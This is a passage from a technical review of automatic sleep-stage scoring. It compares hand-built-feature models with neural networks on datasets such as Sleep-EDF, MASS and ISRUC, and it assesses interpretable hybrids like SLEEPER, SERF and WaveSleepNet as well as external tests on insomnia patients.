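The networks in the last column were first trained on other recordings and then adjusted to each dataset. Van Der Donckt and colleagues set those results aside as not comparable, which is reasonable for testing which method learns more from the same data. A hospital choosing software has less reason to ignore them, because it can get a network already trained elsewhere.

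The gap is far smaller in every column than it is for the yes-or-no questions. On SC-78, the logistic regression had an accuracy of 82.1%, compared with 84.0% for XSleepNet2, the best network trained on that dataset alone. At those rates, the logistic regression would make about 18 more errors in a night of 960 epochs.

### Is it a tie?

Van Der Donckt and colleagues conclude that their approach beats the best networks on the two small datasets and is competitive with them on the two larger ones. Their claim about the small datasets is weaker than it looks.

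The reported macro F1 of 0.810 on SC-20 is just above XSleepNet2's 0.809, but it comes from a boosted model trained on the 58 other people in SC-78, while XSleepNet2 trained on 19 people at a time. When boosting trained on the same 19, it scored 0.802. Logistic regression tied with XSleepNet2 under equal conditions. On ST, the feature models beat the only network in the comparison that was trained on that dataset alone.

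The networks' scores come from their own papers. Van Der Donckt and colleagues matched the number of cross-validation folds, but they could not test whether any difference was statistically significant, because most of those papers don't report results for each person.

A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Mai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AISleep*, ran a different program on the same 20 people and found that accuracy varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that spread, the average over 20 people has a standard error of

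$$\frac{5.4}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 1.2 \text{ points},$$

so its 95% range is more than two points either way. Comparing two models person by person would be more precise, since some recordings are hard for every model, but that requires the missing scores. Differences of a point or less on 20 people therefore can't show that one model is better, or that the two are equal.

The networks do better on the larger datasets, although picking the best of many networks slightly exaggerates their lead. On SC-78, five of the ten network results in the comparison are above both feature models and five are below both, so the feature models are about as good as a typical network there.

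The feature-based models fell short more clearly on MASS, where the best network, SimpleSleepNet, beat boosting by 0.030 and logistic regression by 0.040. Boosting and logistic regression also used the chin signal, which none of the networks in the comparison received. Without it, boosting fell to 0.809 and logistic regression to 0.794, while TinySleepNet scored 0.832 from EEG alone.

The chin signal seems to help more on MASS than Van Der Donckt and colleagues suggest. They report a benefit of 0.001 to 0.008 across all measures, but in their own results it raises the macro F1 of logistic regression on MASS by 0.013. The chin signal could add little in SC-20 and SC-78 because the equipment stored only one chin value per second.

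They attribute the overall pattern to networks needing a lot of data. Results from SleepTransformer, a neural network, give this some support. It scored 0.743 on SC-78 when it trained on that dataset alone, and 0.788 when it had trained on other recordings first. But dataset size can't fully explain the pattern, because the networks' lead was largest on MASS, which has 59,317 epochs, much closer to SC-20's 42,230 than to SC-78's 195,168.

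### A re-test on patients with sleep disorders

Nearly everyone in these four datasets was healthy, which is not true of sleep clinic patients. Al-Hussaini and Mitchell (2022), in *Performance and utility trade-off in interpretable sleep staging*, tried a similar feature set on ISRUC, where every patient had evidence of a sleep disorder. They cite Van Der Donckt's paper under an earlier title, in which simple techniques "outperform deep learning". The current title replaces "outperform" with "are competitive to".

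ISRUC has more channels, so the same method produced 2,488 features there. They compared this set with SERF's shorter one, which is based on the manual and has no features from neighboring epochs.

| Input | Model | Sleep-EDF accuracy | ISRUC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long feature set, cut to 10% | Logistic regression | 80.9% | 76.0% |
| Long feature set, cut to 10% | Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | 83.6% | 75.0% |
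| Manual-based set, cut to 90% | Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | 82.5% | 79.0% |
| Raw signal | U-Time | 86.2% | 84.0% |

On ISRUC, the long feature set fell eight or nine points short of U-Time. The comparison was unfair, though, because Al-Hussaini and Mitchell kept only 249 of the long set's 2,488 features but 78 of the 87 in the manual-based set. They also ranked the features one at a time. Because the features overlap heavily, near-copies of one can take the place of others that would have added new information.

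Still, cutting features may not explain the whole drop. On Sleep-EDF, the long set lost just as large a share of its features, yet boosting reached 83.6%. With every feature available, Van Der Donckt and colleagues got 83.1% on SC-78 and 83.6% on ST. The test subjects differed, but these scores show no sign that the cut did serious harm. Perhaps general statistics of the signal work well on regular, healthy sleep and less well on disturbed sleep, where detecting individual spindles and slow waves helps more. Neither team ran all 2,488 features on ISRUC, which would settle the question.

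With only ten test patients, small differences on ISRUC mean little. Boosting on the same manual-based features scored 77.4% in the SERF paper and 79.0% here, with different settings. U-Time's lead does hold up, though, as every model that used only hand-built features scored at least five points lower on ISRUC.

### Better features for the eyes

The feature models lost most on REM and N1, so the eye channel is an obvious place to improve them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Effective and Interpretable Sleep Stage Classification Approach*, designed two features for this channel. One counts large eye movements (swings of more than 120 microvolts within 1.5 seconds). The other removes those movements, along with half a second on either side, and measures how much the remaining signal changes from one sample to the next. The signal between large eye movements is smoother in REM sleep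 than in other sleep stages.

One study started with 76 features from one EEG channel and the eye channel, and found that accuracy stopped improving at about 25 features. A boosted tree model using the selected features, with 300 boosting rounds and trees up to seven tests deep, reached 87.0% accuracy and a kappa of 0.81. The test covered 75 of the 78 people in SC-78, split into five groups that kept each person's two nights together.

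That is two points above the best network in Van Der Donckt's comparison and four above the boosted model in the same comparison, which had about 40 times as many features and also used neighboring epochs. The reported F1 score of 86.6% is so close to the accuracy that it is probably weighted by the number of epochs in each stage, in which case N1 hardly affects it. The split by person looks sound, but another group needs to confirm such a large gain from so few features of single epochs before it outweighs the other results.

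Small studies can give an even more misleading picture of N1. *Automated Multimodal Sleep Staging Using DWT-Based Wavelet Decomposition and Explainable Machine Learning* tested four classical models on 37 features from the EEG, eye and chin channels. The best reached 75.2% accuracy, a macro F1 of 0.732, and an F1 of 0.668 for N1, which is very high for that stage. However, the test used only 1,946 epochs from 30 nights of Sleep-EDF, or about 65 per night, so the mix of stages may have been very different from that of a whole night. The cross-validation balanced the stages across folds, which doesn't by itself keep each person's epochs in the same fold.

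### Staging without any labels

Mai and colleagues went further and dropped the training labels. Their program, AISleep, stages each night on its own, from a single EEG channel, in steps that resemble the manual:

1. Epochs with strong gamma waves (25 to 50 Hz) are Wake with open eyes. The program finds the cut-off between strong and weak from that night's own distribution.
2. Epochs with strong spindle activity are N2 or N3. The program first finds the person's own spindle frequency, near 14 Hz.
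3. Epochs in which slow waves take up a large share of the time are N3.
4. Epochs with a strong rhythm between 5 and 20 Hz that isn't due to spindles are Wake with closed eyes.
5. Everything left is REM, unless it lasts less than ten minutes and the stages around it are closer to Wake, in which case it is N1.

In the last step, the program has to separate REM from N1 by duration and position alone, because it uses a single EEG channel and has no eye or chin signal.

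AISleep agreed with the technicians on 82.0% of epochs from the 20 young adults of SC-20. On SC-78 it reached 76.1%, with a macro F1 of 0.657, and accuracy fell with age, as spindles and slow waves weaken in older people. On 42 patients with sleep disorders from a hospital in Nanjing, it reached 66.0%. The F1 score for N1 was below 0.2 on both SC-78 and the Nanjing patients. For REM, it dropped from 0.737 on SC-78 to 0.409 in the patients, whose sleep stages no longer follow the usual order.

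AISleep's scores beat those of three trained programs that had never trained on the test dataset. On SC-78, YASA reached 70.6%, and two neural networks, SleePyCo and TinySleepNet, reached 53.3% and 50.4%. The two networks had trained only on the 42 Nanjing patients, however, so this was a weak comparison. When they trained on SC-78 and were tested on the patients, they were within three to five points of AISleep, and SleePyCo had a slightly higher macro F1. Van Der Donckt's boosted model, a feature model trained on labels from SC-78, was seven points more accurate than AISleep on that dataset.

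AISleep is also harder to interpret than its list of steps makes it look. It first reduces each epoch's whole frequency spectrum to a point on a two-dimensional map, where similar epochs lie close together, and then uses gamma power, spindles and slow waves to decide which regions of the map belong to which stage. Since it doesn't apply the cut-offs to each epoch directly, an epoch with weak spindles can be labeled N2 because its neighbors on the map have strong ones. The map's axes have no physical meaning, so a clinician can check why a region was assigned to a stage but not why an epoch falls in that region.

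### Written rules for the order of stages

Rules can also govern the sequence of stages instead of the signal. In *StageGuard*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied two kinds of rules to six existing neural networks. One kind covers transitions that are rare in healthy people, such as going straight from Wake to REM. The other sets a minimum duration for sleep stages, which is two 30-second epochs for both REM and non-REM sleep.

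StageGuard takes the probabilities a network gives for each epoch and searches for the sequence of stages with the highest total score. Each epoch adds the logarithm of its stage's probability, and each change of stage adds the logarithm of how common that change is. An ordinary change might have a probability of 0.2, and a rare one, such as a direct jump from Wake to REM, 0.001. StageGuard would therefore choose the jump to REM over an ordinary change only if the network's evidence for REM were about 200 times as strong. Odds of 14 to 1 in each of two consecutive epochs would be roughly enough, since 14 × 14 is 196. StageGuard also enforces minimum durations, however strong the evidence against them. During training, it penalizes the network for giving high probability to rare changes.

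Three tests distinguished only Wake, non-REM and REM, rather than the five stages of a full PSG. They covered 16 mice, 25 people from the Sleep Heart Health Study using only heart and breathing signals, and 32 people monitored by radar. A fourth test distinguished only sleep from wakefulness, using the wrist movements of 31 adults. With the heart and breathing signals, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 3.7 points depending on the network, and the weakest network gained most. With radar, the gains were 3.6 to 4.8 points. In the mice, the average error in the time to the first REM sleep fell from 21.3 to 8.7 minutes for one network.

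StageGuard's rules may be too strict. Rare changes made up 2.1% of all steps between epochs in the experts' labels, but only 0.1% to 0.8% in StageGuard's output. Wang and colleagues report that StageGuard keeps 91% of the rare changes that experts marked, which is hard to reconcile with those rates. They advise against using the default settings for patients with narcolepsy, because a direct change from Wake to REM is a diagnostic sign in these patients.

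A clinician can inspect and change every rule StageGuard places around the neural network, but the network itself is no easier to interpret. The search for the best sequence needs only a probability for each stage in each epoch, which logistic regression can also supply. Wang and colleagues tested StageGuard only on neural networks, so it isn't known how much the same rules would improve a model that uses hand-built features.

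## Can a small tree placed on top of a neural network give both accuracy and transparency?

Models that use only hand-built features lost the most accuracy on patients with sleep disorders, and placing rules around a neural network leaves it just as opaque. A compromise is to process the signal with a neural network and use a small tree for the final decision. Al-Hussaini and colleagues built SLEEPER this way, aiming for a model as accurate as a neural network and as easy to interpret as the scoring manual.

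### How SLEEPER turns rules into scores

SLEEPER combines the CNN and the 96 yes-or-no questions that served as separate baselines in the same paper. It does so in four steps:

1. Train the CNN to stage sleep from the raw signal, then remove its last layer. What remains turns each epoch into an embedding *h* of 2,496 numbers.
2. For each question, collect all the training epochs for which the answer is yes, and add up their embeddings (after some rescaling). The sum is that question's prototype, *p*.
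3. Measure how closely each epoch's embedding points in the same direction as each prototype.
4. Train a decision tree on the resulting 96 similarities.

The measure in step 3 is cosine similarity. For epoch *i* and question *j*,

$$p_j = \sum_{i:\ \text{answer } j \text{ is yes}} h_i, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{h_i \cdot p_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert \, \lVert p_j \rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the embedding and the prototype point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

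The first test in the ISRUC tree is whether an epoch has a similarity of at least 0.56 to the prototype for "more than 3 seconds of slow waves at the middle of the head". Of the training epochs that pass, 78% are N3, compared with 6% of those that fail. A further test uses the prototype for more than 12 seconds of slow waves at the front of the head and leads to a group that is 96% N3. Another branch identifies Wake by alpha activity at the back of the head, as the manual does.

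When SLEEPER stages a new epoch, it computes the embedding, the similarities and the path through the tree. It doesn't evaluate any of the 96 questions for that epoch, so it never measures how many seconds of slow waves the epoch contains.

### Regression in two directions

SERF, the successor by Al-Hussaini and Mitchell, adds a recurrent layer to the network. This layer shortens the embedding to 512 numbers and brings in information from neighboring epochs. SERF also replaces the yes-or-no answers with the measured features used in its baselines.

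Instead of adding up embeddings, SERF uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It looks for the matrix *T* that best predicts the embeddings *h* from the features *F*:

$$\min_T \lVert h - FT \rVert^2 + \lVert T \rVert^2, \qquad S = hT^{\top}.$$

Each feature has a row of 512 numbers in *T*. The row for slow waves gives the expected change in the embedding when the slow-wave measurement rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. To get an epoch's slow-wave score, SERF multiplies the epoch's embedding by that row, number by number, and adds up the products. The tree then uses these scores, *S*.

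NormIntSleep, the method that Al-Hussaini and Mitchell proposed in their paper on the performance trade-off, runs the regression the other way. It predicts the features from the embeddings, then rescales each prediction by its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

$$\min_T \lVert F - hT \rVert^2 + \lVert T \rVert^2, \qquad R = hT, \qquad R' = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A slow-wave score of 2 in NormIntSleep therefore means that the slow-wave value predicted from the embedding is two standard deviations above average.

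### How accurate are the hybrids?

SLEEPER's tree reached 78.5% accuracy on ISRUC and 78.3% on the MGH recordings. A tree trained on the yes-or-no answers scored 67.1% and 66.1%, so using similarities instead closed about three quarters of the gap to the CNN.

The two later papers tested all three hybrids on the same split of the data. "CNN-LSTM" is the network that supplies the embeddings for SERF and NormIntSleep.

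| Model | Sleep-EDF accuracy | ISRUC accuracy | N1 epochs found, Sleep-EDF | N1 epochs found, ISRUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on measured features only | 68.7% | 71.6% | 11.0% | 25.0% |
| SLEEPER, tree | 78.8% | 78.0% | 25.6% | 32.9% |
| SERF, tree | 81.2% | 80.5% | 28.3% | 44.0% |
| SERF, boosting | 82.3% | 81.9% | 38.6% | 48.1% |
| NormIntSleep, logistic regression | 85.5% | 79.7% | not reported | not reported |
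| CNN-LSTM | 86.4% | 83.1% | 50.7% | 54.8% |
| U-Time | 86.2% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 50.4% |

Al-Hussaini and Mitchell say that SERF performs within 2% of the best black-box models. This is roughly true of the boosted version on ISRUC, which is 2.1 points less accurate than U-Time, with a ROC-AUC 1.8 points lower and a kappa 0.027 lower. On Sleep-EDF, the gap in accuracy is 3.3 points for logistic regression on SERF's scores, 3.9 for boosting and 5.0 for the tree. The tree, which is the version a person can follow, is 3.5 points behind even on ISRUC. The paper shows a tree of depth 4 but doesn't give the depth of the tree whose results it reports.

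SERF attributes the larger gap on Sleep-EDF to the dataset having only four channels, which rules out some features. NormIntSleep casts doubt on this explanation. Its logistic regression used the same network and 34 manual-based features built the same way, and came within a point of both networks. SERF's method of computing scores probably loses information that NormIntSleep's keeps.

The trees still detect N1 poorly. The SERF paper calls its N1 results comparable to those of the black-box models, but on Sleep-EDF, U-Time found almost twice as many N1 epochs as SERF's tree. In SLEEPER's original test on ISRUC, the tree found 26.9% of N1 epochs, while agreement between the two technicians on N1 was 55.4%.

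The ISRUC test set has only about ten patients, so a two-point difference between models could be chance. The MGH result is more reliable because its test set, a tenth of the collection, has 200 people. On MGH, SLEEPER's tree was 3.3 points less accurate than the CNN, and logistic regression on the same similarities was 1.8 points less accurate.

Of the hybrids, NormIntSleep had the highest average across accuracy, macro F1 and kappa on the two datasets. Its advantage came from Sleep-EDF, though, and on ISRUC none of its versions was as accurate as boosted SERF. The paper names decision trees as a possible final step but reports no result for one, so there is no evidence of how well a small tree would work with NormIntSleep's scores.

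### What does a node called "slow waves" test?

The test labeled "slow waves" at the top of SLEEPER's tree uses a direction in the network's embedding, although a clinician who reads the label will naturally assume that it tests for slow waves.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, determined by how many slow waves an epoch contains and how quiet its background is, meaning how few fast waves it contains. Each unit of slow waves adds (3, 1) to the embedding, and each unit of quietness adds (1, 3). In deep sleep the two usually occur together, so suppose every training epoch with slow waves has one unit of slow waves and two of quietness. Its embedding is (3, 1) + 2 × (1, 3) = (5, 7), and SLEEPER's prototype for slow waves points in that direction.

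Of two new hypothetical epochs, epoch A has no slow waves but a very quiet background (two units of quietness). Epoch B has one unit of slow waves and no quietness, because its background is full of fast activity.

| | Epoch A | Epoch B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual slow waves | 0 | 1 |
| Embedding | (2, 6) | (3, 1) |
| SLEEPER: cosine similarity to (5, 7) | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| SERF: embedding multiplied by (3, 1) | 2×3 + 6×1 = 12 | 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 |
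| NormIntSleep: slow waves predicted from the embedding | (3×2 − 6)/8 = 0 | (3×3 − 1)/8 = 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.9, SLEEPER's "slow waves" node would pass the epoch without slow waves and reject the one with them. The prototype includes everything that epochs with slow waves have in common, which here is mostly a quiet background.

SERF does better in one respect, because its regression separates the effects of the two properties and correctly estimates that slow waves add (3, 1) to the embedding. But SERF then multiplies the embedding by (3, 1), and the quiet background also moves the embedding partly in that direction. Epoch A therefore scores higher than epoch B even though the regression fits perfectly. The cut-offs in SERF's tree apply to these scores, not to the features, although the paper lists "meaningful feature value cutoffs" among SERF's advantages over SLEEPER.

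SERF's recurrent layer also makes an epoch's embedding depend partly on the epochs around it, so an epoch without slow waves in the middle of a long run of N3 could get a high slow-wave score because of its neighbors. The same is true of NormIntSleep.

NormIntSleep gets both epochs right in this example because it solves for the amount of slow waves, and the embedding contains enough information to recover that amount. A real network may not keep that information, since it is trained only to tell the stages apart. If the embedding kept only the sum of slow waves and quietness, epoch A would have a sum of 2 and epoch B a sum of 1. A higher sum usually goes with more slow waves, so the regression would predict more slow waves for epoch A than for epoch B.

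With real recordings, the most likely problem is that the scores reflect the network's own prediction of the sleep stage. Training shapes the CNN's embeddings to separate N3 from the other stages, so similarity to a "slow waves" prototype may largely measure how strongly the network predicts N3. A clinician would then learn little from an explanation such as "N3, because of slow waves" beyond the fact that the network predicted N3.

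The accuracy results also suggest that the scores differ from the features they are named after. On ISRUC, SERF's tree reached 80.5% accuracy using 78 scores, while the baseline tree reached 71.6% using the 78 measured features with the same names. If each score merely restated its feature, accuracy would not have improved.

Some of that gain may come from the network combining several features into one number, which helps a tree because it tests one input at a time. Boosted trees can combine features themselves, and they gained less from the switch, 4.5 points on ISRUC and 1.3 on Sleep-EDF. Their gain probably came from information that the features lack, such as the stages of neighboring epochs. In either case, the number tested at the "slow waves" node isn't a measurement of slow waves.

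### Is the label close enough?

A supporter of these methods could reply that the label was only meant to describe a resemblance. *Interpretable models for automatic sleep stage scoring* (Al-Hussaini, 2020), a thesis on SLEEPER, describes the tree's nodes as based on "a similarity index with those meaningful rules". On this reading, the first node tests whether the network represents an epoch similarly to epochs with more than 3 seconds of slow waves. People learn sleep staging in a similar way, since the manual explains some patterns only through example pictures. A resemblance may also be more useful than a poor detector, such as those used to answer the discarded questions about spindles.

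Software can measure slow waves in a new epoch, just as it did to produce the answers for the training data. It could show the measured duration next to the similarity and flag every epoch where the two disagree. This would protect a clinician from accepting a false reason but wouldn't reveal the true one, because a disagreement shows only that the score depended on something other than slow waves.

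How well this reply works depends on how often the label and the measurement disagree, which none of the three papers reports. Researchers could easily check this. For SLEEPER, they could count how many of the test epochs that pass the first node actually have more than 3 seconds of slow waves. For NormIntSleep, they could correlate each predicted feature with its measured value in the test patients. They could also filter the slow waves out of an N3 epoch and see whether the slow-wave score falls while the other scores stay the same.

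Al-Hussaini and Mitchell instead judge the explanations by whether they match clinical expectations. They ran NormIntSleep on ISRUC with two feature sets and used SHAP to rank the scores in a boosted model. With the set based on the manual, slow waves ranked among the top three scores and contributed to N3, as a clinician would expect. With the long statistical set, six of the top ten scores had no basis in the manual, and the other four all came from the delta band. They conclude that the manual-based version gives more useful explanations.

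The version that uses the manual's terms is easier to read. The two versions had almost the same accuracy (80.9% and 81.0%) and used embeddings from the same kind of network, trained in the same way. Their explanations differ because the researchers supplied different names. Both explanations could be correct, since an epoch full of slow waves also has unusual statistics, but neither the accuracy nor the match with the manual can show whether they are.

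Accuracy is weak evidence here for a mathematical reason. NormIntSleep's scores are weighted sums of the embedding, and logistic regression takes weighted sums of those scores, so it ends up computing weighted sums of the embedding, just as the network's last layer does. If the 34 scores keep the few directions in the embedding that separate the five stages, logistic regression will be nearly as accurate as the network, whatever the scores are called.

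Of the three methods, NormIntSleep has the best-justified labels, because each score is at least an estimate of the named quantity and anyone with the recording can check it. It is harder to argue that SLEEPER's and SERF's scores measure more than a resemblance.

### Training a simple model to imitate a network

Another way to use a network is to train a simpler model to copy its output and then discard the network. A technician's label for a borderline epoch is just "N2", but a network might give N2 a probability of 55% and N3 40%. The simpler model may learn more from those probabilities than from the label, because they show how close the epoch was to N3.

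Al-Hussaini and colleagues included this method, called mimic learning, among their baselines. They trained a gradient boosting model on probabilities from a network with convolutional and recurrent layers. The mimic model reached 62.1% on ISRUC, about seven points below a boosted model trained on the 96 yes-or-no answers and the technicians' labels. On MGH it reached 67.5%, about two points above the corresponding boosted model.

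This is only weak evidence against imitation, because the paper describes the method in a single sentence and doesn't specify the imitator's inputs. If those inputs leave out the information the network uses to recognize REM, the imitator can't reproduce the network's REM decisions, even with better training labels.

The imitator is also a poor explanation of the network. If the network was about as accurate as the paper's CNN (82.4% on ISRUC), an imitator with 62.1% accuracy must have predicted a different sleep stage from the network on at least a fifth of epochs. It can't explain the network's predictions on those epochs. And since this imitator was a boosted model, a person couldn't have followed its calculation anyway.

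### Networks built around readable parts

SLEEPER and its successors attach names to a network after training it. Other researchers build the readable part into the network and train everything together.

Niknazar and Mednick (2022), in *A multi-level interpretable sleep stage scoring system*, put the readable part at the start. An ordinary CNN can learn pattern detectors of any shape. Theirs restricts the detectors in its first layer to a wave that swells and fades:

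$$G(t) = e^{-\pi (t-u)^2 / |\sigma|} \cos(2\pi f t).$$

The frequency *f*, the width *σ* and the timing *u* fully describe each detector. A detector with *f* at 13 Hz and a suitable width looks like a spindle, and one with *f* near 1 Hz looks like a slow wave. The network has 32 such detectors for the EEG and eight for the eye channel, so 120 numbers describe the whole layer.

These detectors avoid the labeling problem, because a 13 Hz detector by definition measures how well the signal matches a 13 Hz wave. But the later layers are ordinary neural network layers. The network combines the 40 outputs into 256 new signals, passes those through five more convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and then sends the stage probabilities for nine neighboring epochs to a recurrent network. To find out which waves matter for which stage, Niknazar and Mednick have to use a post-hoc method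 that measures how sensitive the output is to each detector. In SLEEPER, by contrast, the last step is readable but the meaning of the inputs is uncertain.

Pei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *WaveSleepNet*, put the readable part near the end. Their network divides the embedding of a single EEG channel into many short patches and compares each patch with a set of learned "wave prototypes". It converts the squared distance *d* between a patch and a prototype into a similarity:

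$$\text{similarity} = \ln\frac{d + 1}{d + \varepsilon},$$

where *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A patch at distance 1 scores about 0.69 and one at distance 9 about 0.11, so only close matches count for much. Each prototype then yields two scores. The highest similarity shows whether the wave occurs at all, and the average shows how much of the signal it fills. This suits the manual, which requires a single spindle or K-complex for N2 but a minimum share of slow waves for N3. The last layer multiplies each score by a weight for each stage and adds up the results, like a scoring sheet.

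Three penalties used in training also help make the model readable. One keeps the prototypes apart, another pulls each prototype close to a real piece of training data, and the third pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

Once the prototypes had been learned, Pei and colleagues named them by finding the training segments closest to each one and asking sleep experts to identify them. The experts recognized spindles, K-complexes, slow waves, alpha waves, sawtooth waves, blinks, and traces of rapid eye movements that had leaked into the EEG.

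| Dataset | Macro F1, one WaveSleepNet | Macro F1, five combined | Macro F1, XSleepNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF, 20 people | 79.5% | 81.0% | 80.6% |
| Sleep-EDF, 78 people | 77.1% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| Sleep Heart Health Study | 79.1% | 80.7% | 80.7% |

A single WaveSleepNet trails XSleepNet, a black-box network, by about one to one and a half points. Combining five WaveSleepNets removes the gap but makes the scoring sheet five times as long. With eight prototypes in each network, as in the paper's case study, a reader would face 40 prototypes and 80 scores for every stage. The comparison also favors WaveSleepNet, because combining several copies usually improves other networks too. One of the combined model's reported figures for the 20-person set must be a misprint, because its kappa is 0.87 and its accuracy is 86.5%, and kappa can't exceed accuracy.

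On the 78 people, a single WaveSleepNet and Van Der Donckt and colleagues' logistic regression, which used hand-built features, both had a macro F1 of 0.771. On the 20 people, the logistic regression did slightly better (0.809 against 0.795). WaveSleepNet used only one EEG channel, while the logistic regression used four signals, but a hospital with a full set of recordings wouldn't clearly gain accuracy by choosing a single WaveSleepNet over a linear model whose inputs anyone can recompute.

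WaveSleepNet's labels are also imperfect, as Pei and colleagues document. Some spindles raise the score of the alpha prototype because the two waves have similar frequencies, and the network may then label an N2 epoch as N1. Sharp waves in N2 can count as eye movements, which leads to false REM labels. The network also has no separate prototype for the slower, mixed waves of N1, and recognizes N1 by a weaker match to the alpha prototype than it finds in Wake. As in the two-number example, a score can rise without the wave it is named after. However, each WaveSleepNet score comes from particular patches of the signal, so a clinician can look at that part of the trace and often see the mistake.

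Other recent networks have a weaker claim to being readable. *NeuroSleepNet* (2025) uses attention, which gives each part of the signal a weight when the network combines them. The paper calls the network explainable because high weights often fall on spindles, K-complexes and eye movements, and it illustrates this with recordings from a person left out of training. Like heat maps, though, these weights show only where the evidence is. *Attention on Sleep Stage Specific Characteristics* adds the objection that the pattern of weights itself passes information to the rest of the network, so the weights can't simply be read as a measure of importance. That paper instead proposes selecting certain channels and moments and giving the classifier nothing else. The classifier then can't have used the rest of the recording, although the program that makes the selection still receives all of it.

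*SleepVLM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and produces text. The model receives pictures of the PSG traces and returns a sleep stage with a written justification based on the manual's rules. The paper reports a kappa of 0.767 on held-out recordings from the Montreal archive and 0.743 on patients from another source.

Such a justification is easier for a clinician to use than a similarity score, because the clinician can check on the trace whether, for example, slow waves fill a third of the epoch. But a large neural network generated the text. Even if the slow waves are there, the network may have classified the epoch as N3 for some other reason.

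## Which models hold up on new hospitals, patients and devices?

Most of the scores so far come from internal tests. External tests are a better guide to how a staging program will perform at a new hospital, which has its own patients, equipment and technicians' habits.

The large external tests do not include small trees or logistic regression. Their closest thing to a readable model is gradient boosting on hand-built features, so they can show whether such features keep working in a new hospital as well as learned features do. It is still unknown whether a model small enough to fit on a page would also keep working.

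### Five programs

Vallat and Walker trained YASA, their boosted-tree program, on nights from seven collections in the National Sleep Research Resource, a public American archive. The collections cover ages 5 to 95. In *Deciphering Insomnia* (2025), Hanif, Aloulou and colleagues compared YASA with four other well-known programs. Luna also uses boosted trees, and its developers trained it on the same nights. The other three are neural networks: Stanford's STAGES (2018), U-Sleep (2021) and the Greifswald Sleep Stage Classifier, or GSSC (2023).

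| Program | Model | Training nights | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| YASA | Boosted trees | 3,163 from 7 collections | One central EEG channel; eye and chin channels optional |
| Luna | Boosted trees | The same 3,163 | One central EEG channel |
| STAGES | CNN with recurrent layer | 2,784 from 4 collections | EEG, both eyes and chin |
| GSSC | CNN with recurrent layer | 2,983 from 4 collections | EEG; eye channels optional |
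| U-Sleep | CNN | About 13,300 from 16 collections | EEG and eye channels |

### Nights scored by five technicians

Vallat and Walker ran YASA, STAGES and U-Sleep on the Dreem Open Datasets, which none of the three had trained on. The datasets hold 25 nights from healthy adults in France and 55 from people with sleep apnea at Stanford. Five technicians labeled each epoch, and the consensus label is the stage that most of them chose. Vallat and Walker dropped five of the apnea nights because the recording and its labels differed in length.

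These are the medians over nights, in percent. An asterisk marks a significant difference from YASA.

| | YASA, healthy | STAGES, healthy | U-Sleep, healthy | YASA, apnea | STAGES, apnea | U-Sleep, apnea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.6 | 86.4 | 89.0 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 86.7* |
| Macro F1 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 82.7* | 74.0 | 70.1 | 78.7* |
| F1, Wake | 83.9 | 87.0 | 90.5* | 86.9 | 88.0 | 91.0* |
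| F1, N1 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 61.8* | 39.2 | 41.5 | 50.2* |
| F1, N2 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 87.3 |
| F1, N3 | 87.0 | 81.1 | 84.6 | 77.9 | 57.2* | 79.5 |
| F1, REM | 92.6 | 91.9 | 94.4* | 88.9 | 92.5 | 93.9* |

YASA lost little accuracy on the new recordings. Its median accuracy was 87.5% on the internal test, about one point lower on the healthy Dreem nights and three points lower on the apnea nights.

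U-Sleep still did better than YASA. It led in macro F1 by 4.2 points in healthy adults and 4.7 in the patients, and both differences were significant. It led in accuracy by 2.4 points in each group, or about 23 epochs in a night of 960, but this difference was significant only in the patients. Vallat and Walker therefore describe YASA as on par with U-Sleep in healthy adults. But there were only half as many healthy nights as patient nights, so the healthy sample may have been too small for the same gap to reach significance.

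YASA and STAGES didn't differ significantly in accuracy or macro F1 in either group, but YASA was much better than STAGES at finding N3 in the apnea patients.

The programs had different inputs, which complicates the comparison. YASA used one EEG channel, one eye channel and the chin channel. U-Sleep used both eye channels and every available EEG channel (12 in the healthy group and 8 in the patients). When the eyes move, the signals in the two eye channels swing in opposite directions, so a program with both can more easily tell eye movements from other activity. Vallat and Walker suggest that a second eye channel would help YASA with REM and N1, two of the three stages on which it trailed.

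YASA's errors cluster around changes in sleep stage. On the Dreem nights, it was right on 91.2% of epochs in stable sleep but only 69.0% of those within 90 seconds of a change. In the internal test, the amount of N1 and the number of stage changes predicted a night's accuracy far better than the person's age, sex, race and medical diagnoses. Patients with broken sleep should therefore be harder to stage, whatever their diagnosis.

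### 904 patients with insomnia

Hanif and colleagues tested all five programs on such patients. They used one night from each of 904 people with chronic insomnia at the Hôtel-Dieu hospital in Paris, aged 11 to 87. The reference labels came from the laboratory's most experienced technician, who rescored from scratch any night that somebody else had scored first. These are the average F1 scores:

| Program | Macro F1 | Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM |
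|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSSC | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| U-Sleep | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Luna | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| STAGES | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| YASA | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Every difference in macro F1 was significant, but GSSC and U-Sleep tied on N1 and REM, and GSSC and Luna tied on N3. The paper also reports weighted F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.91, but these can't be weighted averages of the stage scores, because no stage score is above 0.83.

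The two best networks beat both boosted-tree programs, but one of those programs, Luna, beat the STAGES network. Luna's lead over YASA, the other boosted-tree program, was as large as GSSC's lead over U-Sleep, even though Luna and YASA were trained on the same nights. The choice of features and settings can evidently matter as much as the choice between two good networks.

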